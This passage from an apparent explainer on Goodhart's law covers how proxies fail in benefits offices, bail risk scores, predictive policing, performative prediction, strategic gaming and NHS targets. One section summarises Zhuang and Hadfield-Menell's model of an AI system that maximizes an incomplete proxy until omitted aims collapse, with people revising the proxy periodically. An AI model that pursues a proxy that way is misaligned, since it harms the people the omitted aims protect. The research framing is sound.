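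In this construction, the goal falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, so a heavier tail is not always worse. This is only one artificial example, and Majka and El-Mhamdi call for studies of how common such tails are in practice. An operator would find it more useful to know whether one kind of person keeps getting the largest errors.

### When selection leaves the familiar range

Selection that reaches beyond the familiar range of cases can cause extremal failure even without random error. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways this happens.

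One cause of failure is an insufficient model, where analysts have fitted something too simple to a relation that is the same everywhere. Suppose the benefits office studies claimants who had one to four employers in a year and finds average overpayments of $95, $180, $255 and $320. A straight line, $25 plus $75 per employer, fits all four figures to within $5. The true curve is $100 per employer minus $5 times the number of employers squared, but the second term is easy to miss in this range. For a claimant with 16 employers, the line predicts $1,225, which puts the claimant near the top of the ranking, while the true average is $320, the same as for someone with four. Because few people have 16 employers, these errors would barely affect the results of a test on all claims, but they would fill a list of the highest scores.

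The other is a change of regime, in which the relation itself differs beyond some point. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind gauges that read too low in winds above their design limit. In the benefits office, suppose that nearly everyone with more than eight employers works through staffing agencies, which report earnings directly to the office. Overpayments then rise steadily with the number of employers up to eight, but almost vanish above that.

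The remedies differ, because a better curve, fitted to enough data on claimants with one to four employers, might have revealed the bend in the first example. No amount of that data would reveal the staffing agencies, so the office would have to look at claims with more than eight employers or ask somebody who has worked through an agency.

### A risk score in a new place

The failure of a score that moves to a different population is harder to classify. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a risk score that many American courts use before trial, flags people at high risk of violence. According to The Appeal's *How a Tool to Help Judges May Be Leading Them Astray*, researchers built the tool from nearly 750,000 cases in 300 jurisdictions, and 7 percent of the people with the highest violence score in those data were arrested for a new violent crime while on release. In Cook County, which includes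 Chicago, prosecutors charged fewer than 1 percent of people who were flagged and released with a new violent crime between October 2017 and December 2018.

Cook County's problem was a transfer error, a kind of mismatch, because the court applied the score to people its data had never described. If the county had ignored the scores and released defendants at random, the forecasts would probably still have been too high. The problem resembles extremal failure, which Manheim and Garrabrant compare to prediction outside the sample, because a county with less recorded violence looks like a different regime. In extremal failure, however, selection takes cases out of the familiar range. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) similarly treat Cook County's problem as a distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the cases it meets,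 and discuss Goodhart's law separately. They also argue that the miscalibrated thresholds led courts to detain too many people.

The size of the gap is uncertain, partly because the original data recorded arrests while Cook County counted charges. Judges there also kept more than half of the "high risk" defendants in jail until their cases ended, so those who went free may have been the safer ones. Release policy varies a lot. New Jersey released 96 percent of defendants and reported new violent arrests for 14 percent of its highest-risk group, while Kentucky released 69 percent and reported such arrests for 3 percent of people with the violence flag.

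A forecasting tool used in a new setting can also misstate people's risk while still ranking them correctly. In Cook County, flagged people were still about twice as likely as others to face a new violent charge, but the rates were roughly 1 percent and half of 1 percent. Local data can correct the risk estimates, and a judge who knew that the risk was 1 percent might not have seen a reason for jail.

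A flag that predicts poorly will still predict poorly after its level is corrected. Lovins and Magnuson (2026), in *Evidence to Move Forward*, tested the PSA on 7,077 people in Multnomah County, Oregon. Of those with the violence flag, 10.1 percent had a new violent arrest, compared with 5.8 percent of the rest. Because only 485 people were flagged, these rates imply that the flag missed nearly nine in ten of the roughly 430 people who had a new violent arrest. It scored 0.524 on the standard measure of ranking, where 0.5 is chance. The county had withheld the flag from judges from the start, and used the tool's other scores, which worked better, to set the level of supervision after release.

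Lovins and Magnuson warn that the statistical relationships behind such tools "do not automatically transfer from one jurisdiction to another". Before a court uses a score, it can detect a transfer error by testing the score on a random sample of local cases. That sample could easily miss an extremal failure, so the court also needs to test extra cases with the highest scores.

### Aims that the proxy leaves out

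The benefits office selects among claims and also among ways to run itself. A proxy that omits some of the office's aims can push the second choice to an extreme as well. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), the source of Neth's model of omitted features, describes a machine that maximizes such a proxy on a person's behalf. The paper's model has no random error.

Suppose the office has four aims: recovering overpayments, closing cases, paying claimants promptly and giving them good advice. Reaching level s on any aim takes s² of the 100 staff hours available each day, so each further step takes more hours than the last. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the same arithmetic for a website that recommends content. The true value is the sum of the four levels, but management rewards only the first two.

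| Stage | Recovered overpayments | Closed cases | Prompt payments | Good advice | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout, and the omitted aims end at their minimum, as in Neth's example. Before that, the office does well for a while because it had neglected recoveries and closures.

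Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a net loss becomes certain, and can grow past any limit, under two conditions. The first is that large changes in any direction must eventually be either impossible or undesirable, which is typical when returns diminish. The second is that at least one omitted attribute must have a low enough floor. In the table the floor is zero, meaning that claimants get no advice. If wrong advice could drive them into debt, the floor would be lower and the final loss larger.

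Stopping midway, the remedy Neth considers, would be ideal, but an office that watches only the proxy sees no reason to stop. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell instead let a person revise the proxy at regular intervals. The key quantity at each revision is an attribute's sensitivity, the value that one more unit of the resource would add. At the start, an extra hour on recoveries adds about 0.5 to the true value, and an hour less on advice subtracts only about 0.07, so rewarding recoveries and closures is right at first. Midway, all four sensitivities are equal, and after that every hour moved to recoveries lowers the true value.

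They prove that if the proxy covers the attributes with the highest current sensitivities, then any small, efficient change that raises it also raises the true value. "Efficient" means that the machine never reduces an omitted attribute without using the resources this frees. Without that assumption, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch the machine off at once. With that assumption, a person can make many small improvements in a row by updating the proxy before the ranking of the sensitivities changes.

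A stricter version reaches the best possible outcome. In each round, the proxy covers the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the machine holds everything else constant. In the benefits office, a first round could trade advice against recoveries until both are at 5. A second could do the same with prompt payments and closures, bringing the true value to 20, where it stays.

These guarantees require a person who knows at every revision what each aim is currently worth, including the aims outside the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave disagreement between several people to future work, and their model does not specify who should make the revisions. The revisions must also keep pace with the machine. If the office can move from the first row of the table to the last between two annual reviews, it will already be worse off than when it started by the time anyone checks.

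## Failure caused by the decision itself

Selection only picks among existing claims, but when the benefits office acts on a claim, by questioning the claimant or stopping a payment, it can also change how its proxy relates to its goal. This is causal failure. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of someone who uses a model of wind speeds to place windmills. The model may be entirely correct, but enough windmills in one area slow the wind there, and the model no longer holds. This kind of failure can happen without random error or misunderstanding, and they describe three ways it can occur.

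An operator can make a proxy fail by intervening on a cause that the proxy shares with the goal. Suppose a confusing earnings form leads claimants to make mistakes, which cause both overpayments and discrepancies in their files. A benefits office looks for overpayments by ranking claims by their number of discrepancies, and this works until the office rewrites the form. Overpayments then fall, as the office hoped. But the remaining discrepancies come from typing errors and the remaining overpayments come from employers who report late, so the ranking no longer helps the office find overpayments. The new form was still worth having, but the office now needs a new way to rank claims.

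An operator can also intervene on an intermediary, something between the goal and the proxy. Medical need leads people to visit a doctor, and visits lead to costs. If an insurer gives every patient exactly two standard visits a year, costs become the same for everyone and no longer indicate need, even if nobody's health has changed.

Finally, an operator can change the proxy directly. If a university uses grades to find students who need tutoring, and then raises every failing grade to a pass, it can no longer find them. (If teachers raise the grades because their pay depends on them, the failure is adversarial.)

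### Good predictions and bad decisions

A person deciding whether to take an umbrella needs only a weather forecast, because an umbrella does not change the weather and everyone knows what it does in the rain. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe a drug needs to know what the drug will do to the patient. Liu and colleagues use this contrast to separate problems that need only a prediction from problems that need knowledge of cause and effect. Wang and colleagues found no policy problem of the first kind in their analysis. Liu and colleagues offer a possible exception, a program in Los Angeles that predicts who will become homeless and offers them cash. A prediction is enough there if the money works so well that differences between recipients hardly matter.

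A court that demands bail money because a defendant might reoffend may make reoffending more likely. A judge who sees a high risk score may demand money before release, and a defendant who cannot pay stays in jail. *The Heavy Costs of High Bail* (Gupta, Hansman and Frenchman, 2016) studied Philadelphia and Pittsburgh, where defendants were randomly assigned to bail judges, some of whom demanded money more often than others. It estimated that money bail raised the likelihood of conviction by 12 percent and reoffending by 6 to 9 percent.

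Albright (2022), in *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, examined a Kentucky program that automatically released people arrested for low-level offenses, who would usually have faced financial conditions for release. The program cut the time people spent in jail before trial by more than 25 person-years annually, with no detectable effect on rearrests before trial. This result is weak evidence about how automatic release would affect defendants accused of serious crimes.

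Past decisions can also make a dangerous condition look safe. Researchers once used a program to extract rules from the records of pneumonia patients, and it produced the rule that patients with asthma were less likely to die than others. Asthma patients did die less often, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the rule to send them home would remove the care that had protected them. Richard Caruana of Microsoft told the medical journal NCMJ that every model trained on medical data has learned several such patterns, which are "statistically true in the data" but wrong for the model's purpose. Wang and colleagues expect the same failure in most other fields, because a problem important enough for an algorithm usually has some intervention in place already.

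Even when an intervention does no harm, a risk score may not identify the people it would help. Wang and colleagues give the example of a student who will probably drop out because of a planned move to another city. Tutoring would not keep that student in school. Liu and colleagues describe an American program that scores people on unemployment benefits from 1 to 20 by how long they will probably need the benefits, and requires those with high scores to use employment and training services. In one study, the predictions were better than those of earlier models in other states, but they were generally unrelated to how much the services helped. Ranking people by risk was therefore little better than choosing them at random as a way to reach those who would benefit most.

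An agency may still have good reason to serve the people at highest risk first, since they may be the worst off. Effects are also much harder to estimate than risks, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the service. Liu and colleagues ask agencies that choose by risk to defend the choice on moral grounds rather than assume it is efficient.

### Outcomes that nobody records

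Decisions also determine which outcomes an operator can see. The benefits office finds out whether a claim involves an overpayment only if inspectors check it. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from medical testing, child welfare, hiring, student placement, credit and financial auditing.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls advising a company that made very small loans and wanted to know whether software could improve on its loan officers. The company could look up whether borrowers had repaid loans that an officer had granted and the software would have refused, but it had no repayment record for applicants whom an officer had refused and the software would have approved.

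A lender therefore sees the loans it should have refused but not the ones it should have granted. As D'Amour notes, the visible errors mainly cost the lender money, while the hidden ones mainly hurt applicants. The benefits office has the opposite problem, since its inspectors see every needless check but none of the overpayments they missed. More testing on the same records does not help. Liu and colleagues cite research in which tests on approved borrowers misrepresented how accurate and fair credit models were for all applicants.

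The office makes the problem worse if it treats unchecked claims as honest. If it checked 100 of 10,000 claims, the other 9,900 would enter the next round of training with an unverified "no fraud" label.

### How a record can confirm itself

Suppose two districts have the same true rate of some offense, but police happen to have recorded 10 incidents in District A and 11 in District B. Every day the department sends all its officers to check the district with more recorded incidents, and they would find 5 incidents in either district.

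| | Record for A | Record for B |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 11 |
| After 20 days, with all checks in the district with the higher record | 10 | 111 |
| After 20 days, with checks split equally | 60 | 61 |

B now appears from the records to have eleven times as much crime as A. Each day's forecast that officers would find incidents in B came true, so testing the forecasts against the department's records would reveal no error. Sending officers to B intervenes on an intermediary, because their checks come between an incident and its record.

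Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, analyzed a milder rule that sends patrols to each area in proportion to the incidents recorded there. They model the record as an urn that contains a red ball for each incident in area A and a black ball for each one in area B. Each day one officer draws a ball, puts it back and visits the matching area. If the officer finds an incident, another ball of that color goes into the urn. The model favors the software by assuming that the officer finds crime at its true rate and that patrols do not change that rate. The initial version of the model also leaves out reports from residents.

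If both areas have the same crime rate, A's share of the patrols eventually settles, but usually not at half. The final share is drawn at random from a Beta distribution that depends only on the balls in the urn at the start. With 10 red balls and 11 black ones, A's final share averages 48 percent, and in 19 out of 20 cases it lies between 27 and 68 percent. A longer starting record makes the result more predictable but no more accurate. If A starts with 1,000 balls and B with 3,000, A's share stays close to 25 percent despite the equal crime rates.

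If the rates differ at all, the area with the higher rate eventually gets all the patrols. Suppose officers find an incident on 10 percent of visits to A and 11 percent of visits to B. Patrols in proportion to crime would put 52 percent of visits in B, but B's share instead grows toward 100 percent. With rates this close, the shift is very slow. If both areas start with 10 recorded incidents, then, ignoring chance variation, A would have about 35 billion by the time B received nine in ten patrols. The shift is faster when the gap is wider or when old records drop out.

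Ensign and colleagues also ran simulations with Oakland, California, drug crime data from an earlier study by Lum and Isaac. The police had recorded 609 incidents in the region with the most and 7 in another region picked at random, a ratio of 87 to 1. Estimates based partly on health surveys put the true ratio at about 1.6 to 1, which would justify sending 61 percent of patrols to the first region. In an urn model where old records gradually disappeared, that region's share approached 100 percent within 1,000 simulated days. In simulations of PredPol, a commercial program that forecasts where crime will occur, patrol shares varied widely from run to run and did not settle at the right level.

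Their proposed correction is to discard some of the incidents that officers discover. If 90 percent of patrols go to A, the department drops each incident found there with a probability of 90 percent, and each incident found in B with a probability of 10 percent. Let a be A's share of patrols, and λ_A and λ_B the true rates. The department then adds new records at these rates:

A: a × λ_A × (1 − a)

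B: (1 − a) × λ_B × a

Both expressions contain a(1 − a), so the two records grow in proportion to the true rates. A department can do this without access to the software's code, because it changes only the data it feeds in. In the simulations, patrol shares then moved towards the right levels, though PredPol's remained noisy.

The correction cannot help the two districts in the table, because the department can learn only about places it sometimes visits. Every check takes place in B, so the department would discard every new record and stay at 10 and 11 forever.

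Calls from residents reduce the problem because they do not depend on where the officers are. When calls and discoveries had equal weight in the simulations, the error shrank but did not disappear. The correction also assumes that calls and discoveries both follow the true crime rate. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence that crime reporting does not follow it, and say their solution might fail in that case. If people in one area rarely call the police, discarding other records will not make up for the missing calls.

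### Models that change their own data

Patrols may also deter crime, in which case the true rates change as well as the records. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a general theory of predictions that influence what they predict. Let θ stand for a model's settings and D(θ) for the distribution of cases that results when an operator uses that model. If ℓ(Z; θ) is the model's loss, or error, on a case Z, its average loss on the data it brings about is

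PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

A model is optimal if no other model has a lower PR. It is stable if it is the best model for the data its own use produces, so retraining on those data returns the same model. A stable model may not be optimal, because another model might produce data on which it makes smaller errors.

A lending version of Perdomo and colleagues' coin-toss example shows the difference. A lender has two groups of applicants of equal size. If its predictions had no effect, 60 percent of the higher-risk group and 40 percent of the lower-risk group would default. But the lender charges more interest when it predicts a higher risk, which makes repayment harder. Each percentage point of predicted risk above 50 raises the actual risk by a quarter of a point, and each point below 50 lowers it by the same amount.

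| Model | Predicted default, higher-risk group | Actual default, higher-risk group | Average squared error, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on old data | 60% | 62.5% | 0.235 |
| Stable | 63.3% | 63.3% | 0.232 |
| Optimal | 70% | 65% | 0.230 |

Retraining leads from the first row to the second. The lender sees that 62.5 percent defaulted and predicts this figure next time, which raises defaults to 63.1 percent, and so on until the predicted and actual rates are both 63.3 percent. The optimal model, meaning the one with the lowest prediction error, overstates the risk of the higher-risk group and understates that of the other. This widens the gap between the groups' default rates and makes their outcomes easier to predict. The gain in accuracy comes from pushing more of the higher-risk borrowers into default.

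Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ / β.

Here ε limits how far the data can shift when the model changes by a given amount, γ is the least curvature of the loss as the settings vary, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change with the settings or the data. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ, so the distance keeps shrinking if εβ/γ is below 1. For the lender, each round cuts the distance to a quarter of what it was.

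Retraining can go back and forth forever if a small change in the model causes a large change in the data. Suppose a school tutors students whose predicted risk of dropping out is at least 50 percent. In one group, everyone drops out without tutoring and nobody does with it. If the model predicts 100 percent for this group, the school tutors them all and they all stay. A warning that leads to effective help looks like a false alarm in the records, so the next model, trained on those records, predicts 0 percent. Tutoring stops and they all drop out. The single prediction with the lowest average squared error is 50 percent, which is wrong about every student but keeps the tutoring going.

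When the data respond only weakly to the model, stable and optimal models are close together. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, for losses that curve enough, the distance between them is at most 2Lε/γ, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) points out that the gap can be large when the effects are stronger, and develops methods that minimize PR directly under certain conditions. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a survey, reports that minimizing PR is generally much harder than finding a stable model. An operator can confirm that a model is stable just by retraining it on the data it brought about, but confirming that it is optimal requires knowing how the data would respond to every other model.

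A model can be both stable and optimal in this sense and still fail the goal, because the loss measures error against the label. In the two districts, if a model predicts that all recorded incidents will be in B, the department sends all its checks there, and officers record incidents only in B. Retraining the model on only the latest data would not change it. A model that predicts all incidents in A would do equally well. Both models predict the resulting records without error but are wrong about where crime occurs.

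Kehrenberg and colleagues warn against treating performative prediction as Goodhart's law under a new name, because data can change without anyone manipulating a measure. For example, a navigation app can send so many drivers down the fastest route that the route becomes congested. The warning makes sense if Goodhart's law covers only manipulation, but causal failure, as Manheim and Garrabrant define it, already includes such cases.

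### What experiments could measure

Liu and colleagues reported in 2025 that developers still judged most systems by their predictive accuracy and that nothing held them accountable for whether people were better off. In a six-year randomized trial at Georgia State University, advising based on student data raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points, but an observational study of Wisconsin's dropout warning system suggested little or no effect.

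Some experiments randomize whether a decision-maker sees the score. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyzes about 1,900 bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. In roughly half of them, chosen at random, the judge saw the defendant's scores on the Public Safety Assessment and a recommendation for or against cash bail.

The design partly solves the selective labels problem. Nobody knows how many defendants given cash bail would have offended if the judge had released them without it. But random assignment makes the two groups alike, so the total number who would have offended if released without bail is about the same in both and cancels out of the comparison. Suppose judges without the score set bail for 30 of 100 defendants, and 12 of the other 70 offend. Judges with the score set bail for 25 of 100, and 14 of the other 75 offend.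 Whatever the total, the score has led to 2 more missed offenders and 3 fewer cases of needless bail. This works only if showing judges the score affects defendants solely through the judges' decisions.

In Dane County, judges who saw the recommendation followed it 5.6 percentage points more often, but their error rate did not change. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimated that the recommendations alone would have done worse than the judges at predicting missed court dates and new violent crime, and would have tended to impose more needless bail. The estimate is a range because nobody knows how defendants would have behaved if released in cases where the software favored release but the judge set bail.

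The trial tested how well judges could tell which defendants would offend if released without bail. It did not test what bail does to people, so it could not show whether bail raises the risk it was meant to reduce. Researchers can test this where defendants are assigned to judges at random, as in Philadelphia and Pittsburgh. An agency can also compare people just above and just below a threshold, or draw lots among people with tied scores when places run out. Either way, the results apply only to people near the threshold.

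To detect feedback, an operator must also check cases that the score would pass over. The benefits office could reserve 10 of its 100 checks for claims chosen at random. This would show how common overpayments are among all claims and give the next model some labels from claims that the last one had not selected. If one claim in 50 involves an overpayment, though, the random checks would find only one every five rounds on average, so this would take time. In other settings, random decisions can be costly or wrong. A lender loses money on random loans that fail, and a court cannot jail people at random to find out what jail does to them.

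Trials that randomize individual cases can also miss effects that pass through shared staff or records. Liu and colleagues mention a digital health program that did well in a pilot but was ineffective in a larger trial because its limited staff could not help everyone in time. Researchers would have to randomly assign whole districts to use the score or not, and continue through several rounds of retraining, to measure a loop like the one in the two districts. Liu and colleagues say that designing experiments that can handle such complications is an open area of research.

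## Failure when people respond to the measure

Selection and intervention can make a proxy fail even if nobody tries to influence a score. In adversarial failure, people try to influence the score to serve their own aims. Those aims may conflict with the operator's from the start, or the operator may create the conflict by attaching a reward to the proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant call the second case a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that the British in colonial India paid for dead cobras and some people bred cobras to collect the money.

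The people being scored have the most obvious motive to manipulate the measure. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites a study from Indonesia, where governments often judge poverty by possessions. After a census added a question about flat-screen televisions, people understated their ownership by 16 percent in a follow-up survey, to look poorer.

Third parties can profit from other people's scores. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) describes marketplaces for fake reviews and followers. *Strategic Feature Selection* (2026) mentions another example, in health insurance. Some payment systems allocate money to insurers based on their members' recorded diagnoses, so an insurer can gain if doctors record more illness.

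A third party may be able to make a score less accurate without changing anyone's data. Suppose a broker earns a commission on each approved loan and has worked out which applicants score higher with the lender than they should. If the broker sends mainly those applicants, the lender's top scores will contain more error than before. Manheim and Garrabrant describe this as a way for outsiders to make regressional failure worse.

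The operator's staff can change the records behind a score. Thomas and Uminsky report that teachers and principals in at least six American states altered students' test scores as schools came to judge teachers by them. An honest teacher who took over a class with inflated scores could look like a failure when the scores fell back to normal.

### People just below the threshold

Research on how people respond to being scored is called strategic classification. *Beyond Independent Manipulation* (2026) sets out the standard model, in which the operator first chooses a rule. Each person then weighs the benefit of a good decision against the burden of changing the features the rule uses. The operator expects this and tries to choose the rule that will work best after people respond.

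Suppose passing is worth 1 to everyone and each unit of change costs c (here c is a cost, and t is the threshold). A person with a natural score x below t has to pay c(t − x) to pass. This is worth paying if

t − x ≤ 1/c.

Everyone within 1/c below the threshold therefore moves up to it and stops, because going further takes more effort and brings no added benefit. Everyone else stays where they are, either because the threshold is too far away to be worth reaching or because they are already above it.

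Suppose a lender approves scores of 60 or more, and the good borrowers are those with a natural score of at least 60. If a loan is worth 1 to an applicant and each extra point costs 0.1, everyone between 50 and 60 moves up and gets a loan. The lender can respond by raising the threshold to 70. People below 60 then find it too expensive to pass, while those between 60 and 70 pay to move up, so the lender again approves exactly the right borrowers. But a person with a natural score of 62 now has to spend 0.8 to get a loan they used to qualify for at no cost, and the lender's accuracy figures don't include that spending.

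The lender cannot restore its accuracy in this way when raising a score is harder for one group than for another. Suppose people in Group A have more free time or better advice, so each point takes them 0.05 units of effort, while each point still takes people in Group B 0.1 units.

| Threshold | Lowest natural score that passes in A | Lowest natural score that passes in B | The lender's mistakes |
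|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 50 | Approves A from 40 to 60 and B from 50 to 60 |
| 70 | 50 | 60 | Approves A from 50 to 60 |
| 80 | 60 | 70 | Refuses B from 60 to 70 |

A lender that cares most about bad loans will choose 80. It then refuses good borrowers in Group B because people in Group A can game the score more cheaply. Group B borrowers who do qualify still pay twice as much as Group A borrowers with the same natural score. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) notes that earlier research also found that making a rule robust to manipulation can burden groups unequally.

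*Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) cites two 2025 studies suggesting that people game measures in ways that differ substantially from what the rational model predicts. A lender that relied on the model could therefore set its threshold too high, making it harder for good borrowers to qualify in order to prevent gaming that never happens.

### Gaming and improvement

Some responses to a measure help the operator. *How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025) distinguishes features by whether changing them changes the real outcome. A job applicant who learns to program has improved, rather than gamed the score by only adding the word "programming" to a résumé. In the model of *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026), people change their features in response to a rule, but the relation between features and outcomes stays the same. Such a response is not a Goodhart effect,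 because the goal rises with the proxy.

It can be hard to tell whether people have improved what a measure is meant to track or only the measure itself. Lenders in East Africa offer small loans through phone apps, and in a survey in Kenya and Tanzania, people named qualifying for larger loans among their top five reasons for keeping savings in mobile money accounts. A borrower who moves cash from home into the account looks safer but is no better able to repay. One who spends less in order to save is safer. One who borrows the money from a cousin for a week may be worse off than before. The lender sees the same balance in all three cases. It could compare repayment by people who had a given balance before borrowers knew that savings counted with repayment by people who reached that balance afterwards, but this would show only how common each response is, not how a particular borrower had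 responded.

A rule can also weaken people's incentive to improve. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) tested this in numerical experiments based on American credit score statistics. When a firm applied fairness rules but ignored strategic behavior, the rules could equalize approval rates between groups but leave the disadvantaged group with less reason to improve.

### An experiment in Kenya

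In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) tested how real people respond to a decision rule and whether the rule can allow for their response. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded their phone use. The app imitated those that grant loans based on such data. Financial regulations prevented the team from making real loans, so the app paid people according to what it inferred about them.

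In some weeks, participants had no reason to change their behavior. In others, the app offered a randomly chosen payment for one behavior, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. These offers allowed the team to estimate how hard each behavior was to change. Their model assumes that each further change costs more than the last, so that a change of size d costs ½cd². If a rule pays b per unit, the best change is

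d = b/c.

The value of c was about 0.035 for texts sent and about 0.48 for calls made. A payment of one cent per text or call would therefore lead to roughly 29 extra texts a week, but only two extra calls.

If everyone changed their behavior by the same amount, the operator could subtract that amount and lose no accuracy. But people at the 90th percentile for ease of changing their behavior found it twice as easy as people at the 10th, so once a rule rewards sending texts, the number of texts a person sends partly measures their skill at gaming the rule.

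An ordinary rule with one behavior x, weight b and constant a makes the average of (y − a − bx)² as small as possible, where y is the decision the operator would ideally make. The team's "strategy-robust" rule instead minimizes the average of

(y − a − b(x + b/c))²,

which is the error after people have responded. It usually gives less weight to behaviors that are easy for some people to change. The simpler remedy is to leave such behaviors out altogether, but in the team's simulations this also discarded useful information and sometimes made predictions worse.

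In the last stage, people could earn up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) in a week if the app predicted that they were, for example, high earners. The team randomly assigned them an ordinary or a robust rule. Some people learned only what the app was predicting, while others also saw the formula and a calculator. The 2026 online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* gives one such formula as 200 shillings, minus 1 for every 10 texts sent, minus 1 for every 10 evening texts, plus 5 for every 10 calls made.

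The table gives the typical error across all the characteristics the app tried to guess. The error is the difference between what a person received and what they should have received given their actual characteristics.

| Rule | Formula hidden | Formula shown |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Showing people the formula raised the ordinary rule's error by 23 percent (plausible range about 11 to 35 percent). When the operator switched to the robust rule at the same time, the error rose by only 9.3 percent (about 1 to 18 percent). With the formula visible, the robust rule's advantage over the ordinary one is unlikely to be chance for all characteristics together (p = 0.021), but the experiment was too small to tell for income alone (p = 0.495).

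A real lender might get different results. Nobody can raise their income by making more phone calls, so every response in this experiment was gaming, whereas a lender's customers might also become better borrowers. The rules used at most three behaviors and were poor predictors even before people responded to them, since phone use explained only about 3 percent of the variation in income. People also had only a week to respond, for a prize of $10. The method depends on good estimates of how hard each behavior is to change, and guesses are a poor substitute for an experiment. When the team asked 171 people, including researchers and online workers, to predict this difficulty, their predictions had a correlation of only 0.30 with the experiment's measurements.

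People sometimes have to guess what a system rewards. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* cites a 2025 study by Goergen and colleagues, which found that candidates for schools, jobs and research studies tend to present themselves as more analytical when an algorithm assesses them. Such guesses can be wrong. In the Kenya experiment, whose rules ran in 2019 and 2020, 61 percent of the estimated changes in behavior went against what the rule rewarded when the formula was hidden. When people could see the formula, 75 percent went in the rewarded direction.

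### Hospitals and their targets

An institution that is itself scored can control both its records and its treatment of people. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, studied the English National Health Service in the early 2000s. The government condensed about 50 kinds of targets into one published star rating for each of some 600 organizations, and managers with poor results risked public shaming and dismissal. The ratings did not depend on software that decided about patients, but they put the same pressure on staff as any score that determines their careers. Bevan and Hood looked for three kinds of gaming known from Soviet factories:

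- Ratchet effect: next year's target depends on this year's result, so managers avoid doing much better than they have to.
- Threshold effect: a fixed target gives those below it a reason to improve and those above it a reason to slip back.
- Output distortion: managers reach the target at the expense of something important that it does not cover.

Their evidence for ratchet effects is thin and rests mainly on an earlier study of cost targets in the 1990s. Threshold effects were easier to see. Ambulance services had to reach 75 percent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and they tended to meet this target without exceeding it. Some allegedly did so by moving depots from the countryside to towns, which would leave rural patients waiting longer. A government cannot easily fix both problems, because basing targets on past performance strengthens the ratchet effect, while setting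 one target for everyone strengthens the threshold effect.

Output distortion did the clearest harm. Some hospitals made patients wait in ambulances outside the emergency department until staff were confident of seeing them within the four-hour limit. An eye clinic met its target for new patients by canceling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover, and at least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result. Investigators also found that staff in a third of ambulance services had changed recorded response times to bring them under eight minutes.

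In 2002–03, 139 of 158 hospital trusts officially saw 90 percent of emergency patients within four hours, but only 69 percent of patients in a survey said they had been seen that quickly. Two years later, the official figure was 96 percent and the survey figure was 77 percent. Cheating may explain only part of this gap, because patients can misremember their waits and auditors found weaknesses in how hospitals recorded time. The 2002–03 figures also differ slightly in what they measure, since the 90 percent is a level most trusts reached and the 69 percent is a share of patients. But the survey figure rose too, so waits probably got shorter, even if hospitals met the target less often than they reported.

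Later research supports this. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019) estimated that the four-hour target shortened the affected waits by 21 minutes and reduced deaths by 14 percent, although it also distorted doctors' decisions and led them to admit more patients. A target that people game can therefore do more good than harm overall, but the eye patients were harmed by a target that gave other patients faster service.

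Bevan and Hood could not say how common gaming was, because nobody audited the figures systematically. The studies they cite found it in 7 to 33 percent of the organizations examined. They worried that honest managers would see that honesty put them at a disadvantage and start gaming too. Braganza (2019), in *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition*, modeled this pressure on a computer by replacing losing competitors with imitators of the winners. In the model, gaming spreads but eventually levels off. The level depends on how much people care about doing their job well and on how much pursuing only the proxy still advances the goal. Shorter waits save lives even when a manager cares only about the target, which may be why the four-hour limit did good despite the gaming.

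### Whether to keep the rule secret

Many operators hide their rules to make gaming harder. The Kenyan results support this practice, since people who saw the formula changed their behavior in ways that helped them more, which made the ordinary rule less accurate. Björkegren and colleagues cite a case from Colombia, where officials learned the formula that decided who could get social benefits. The manipulation that followed amounted to 7 percent of the national health and social security budget.

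But secrecy often fails. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) points out that people still try to influence a rule they cannot see. Some succeed by testing it. According to a news report that Björkegren and colleagues quote, a fraudster used 30 SIM cards to study a phone lender's decisions for several months, then took $30,000 in a day. An ordinary applicant gets one or two attempts and learns little from them. Secrecy can therefore give the largest advantage to those with the most time and money for gaming. Uncertainty about a rule discourages gaming only if people dislike risk or cannot guess which changes would help them.

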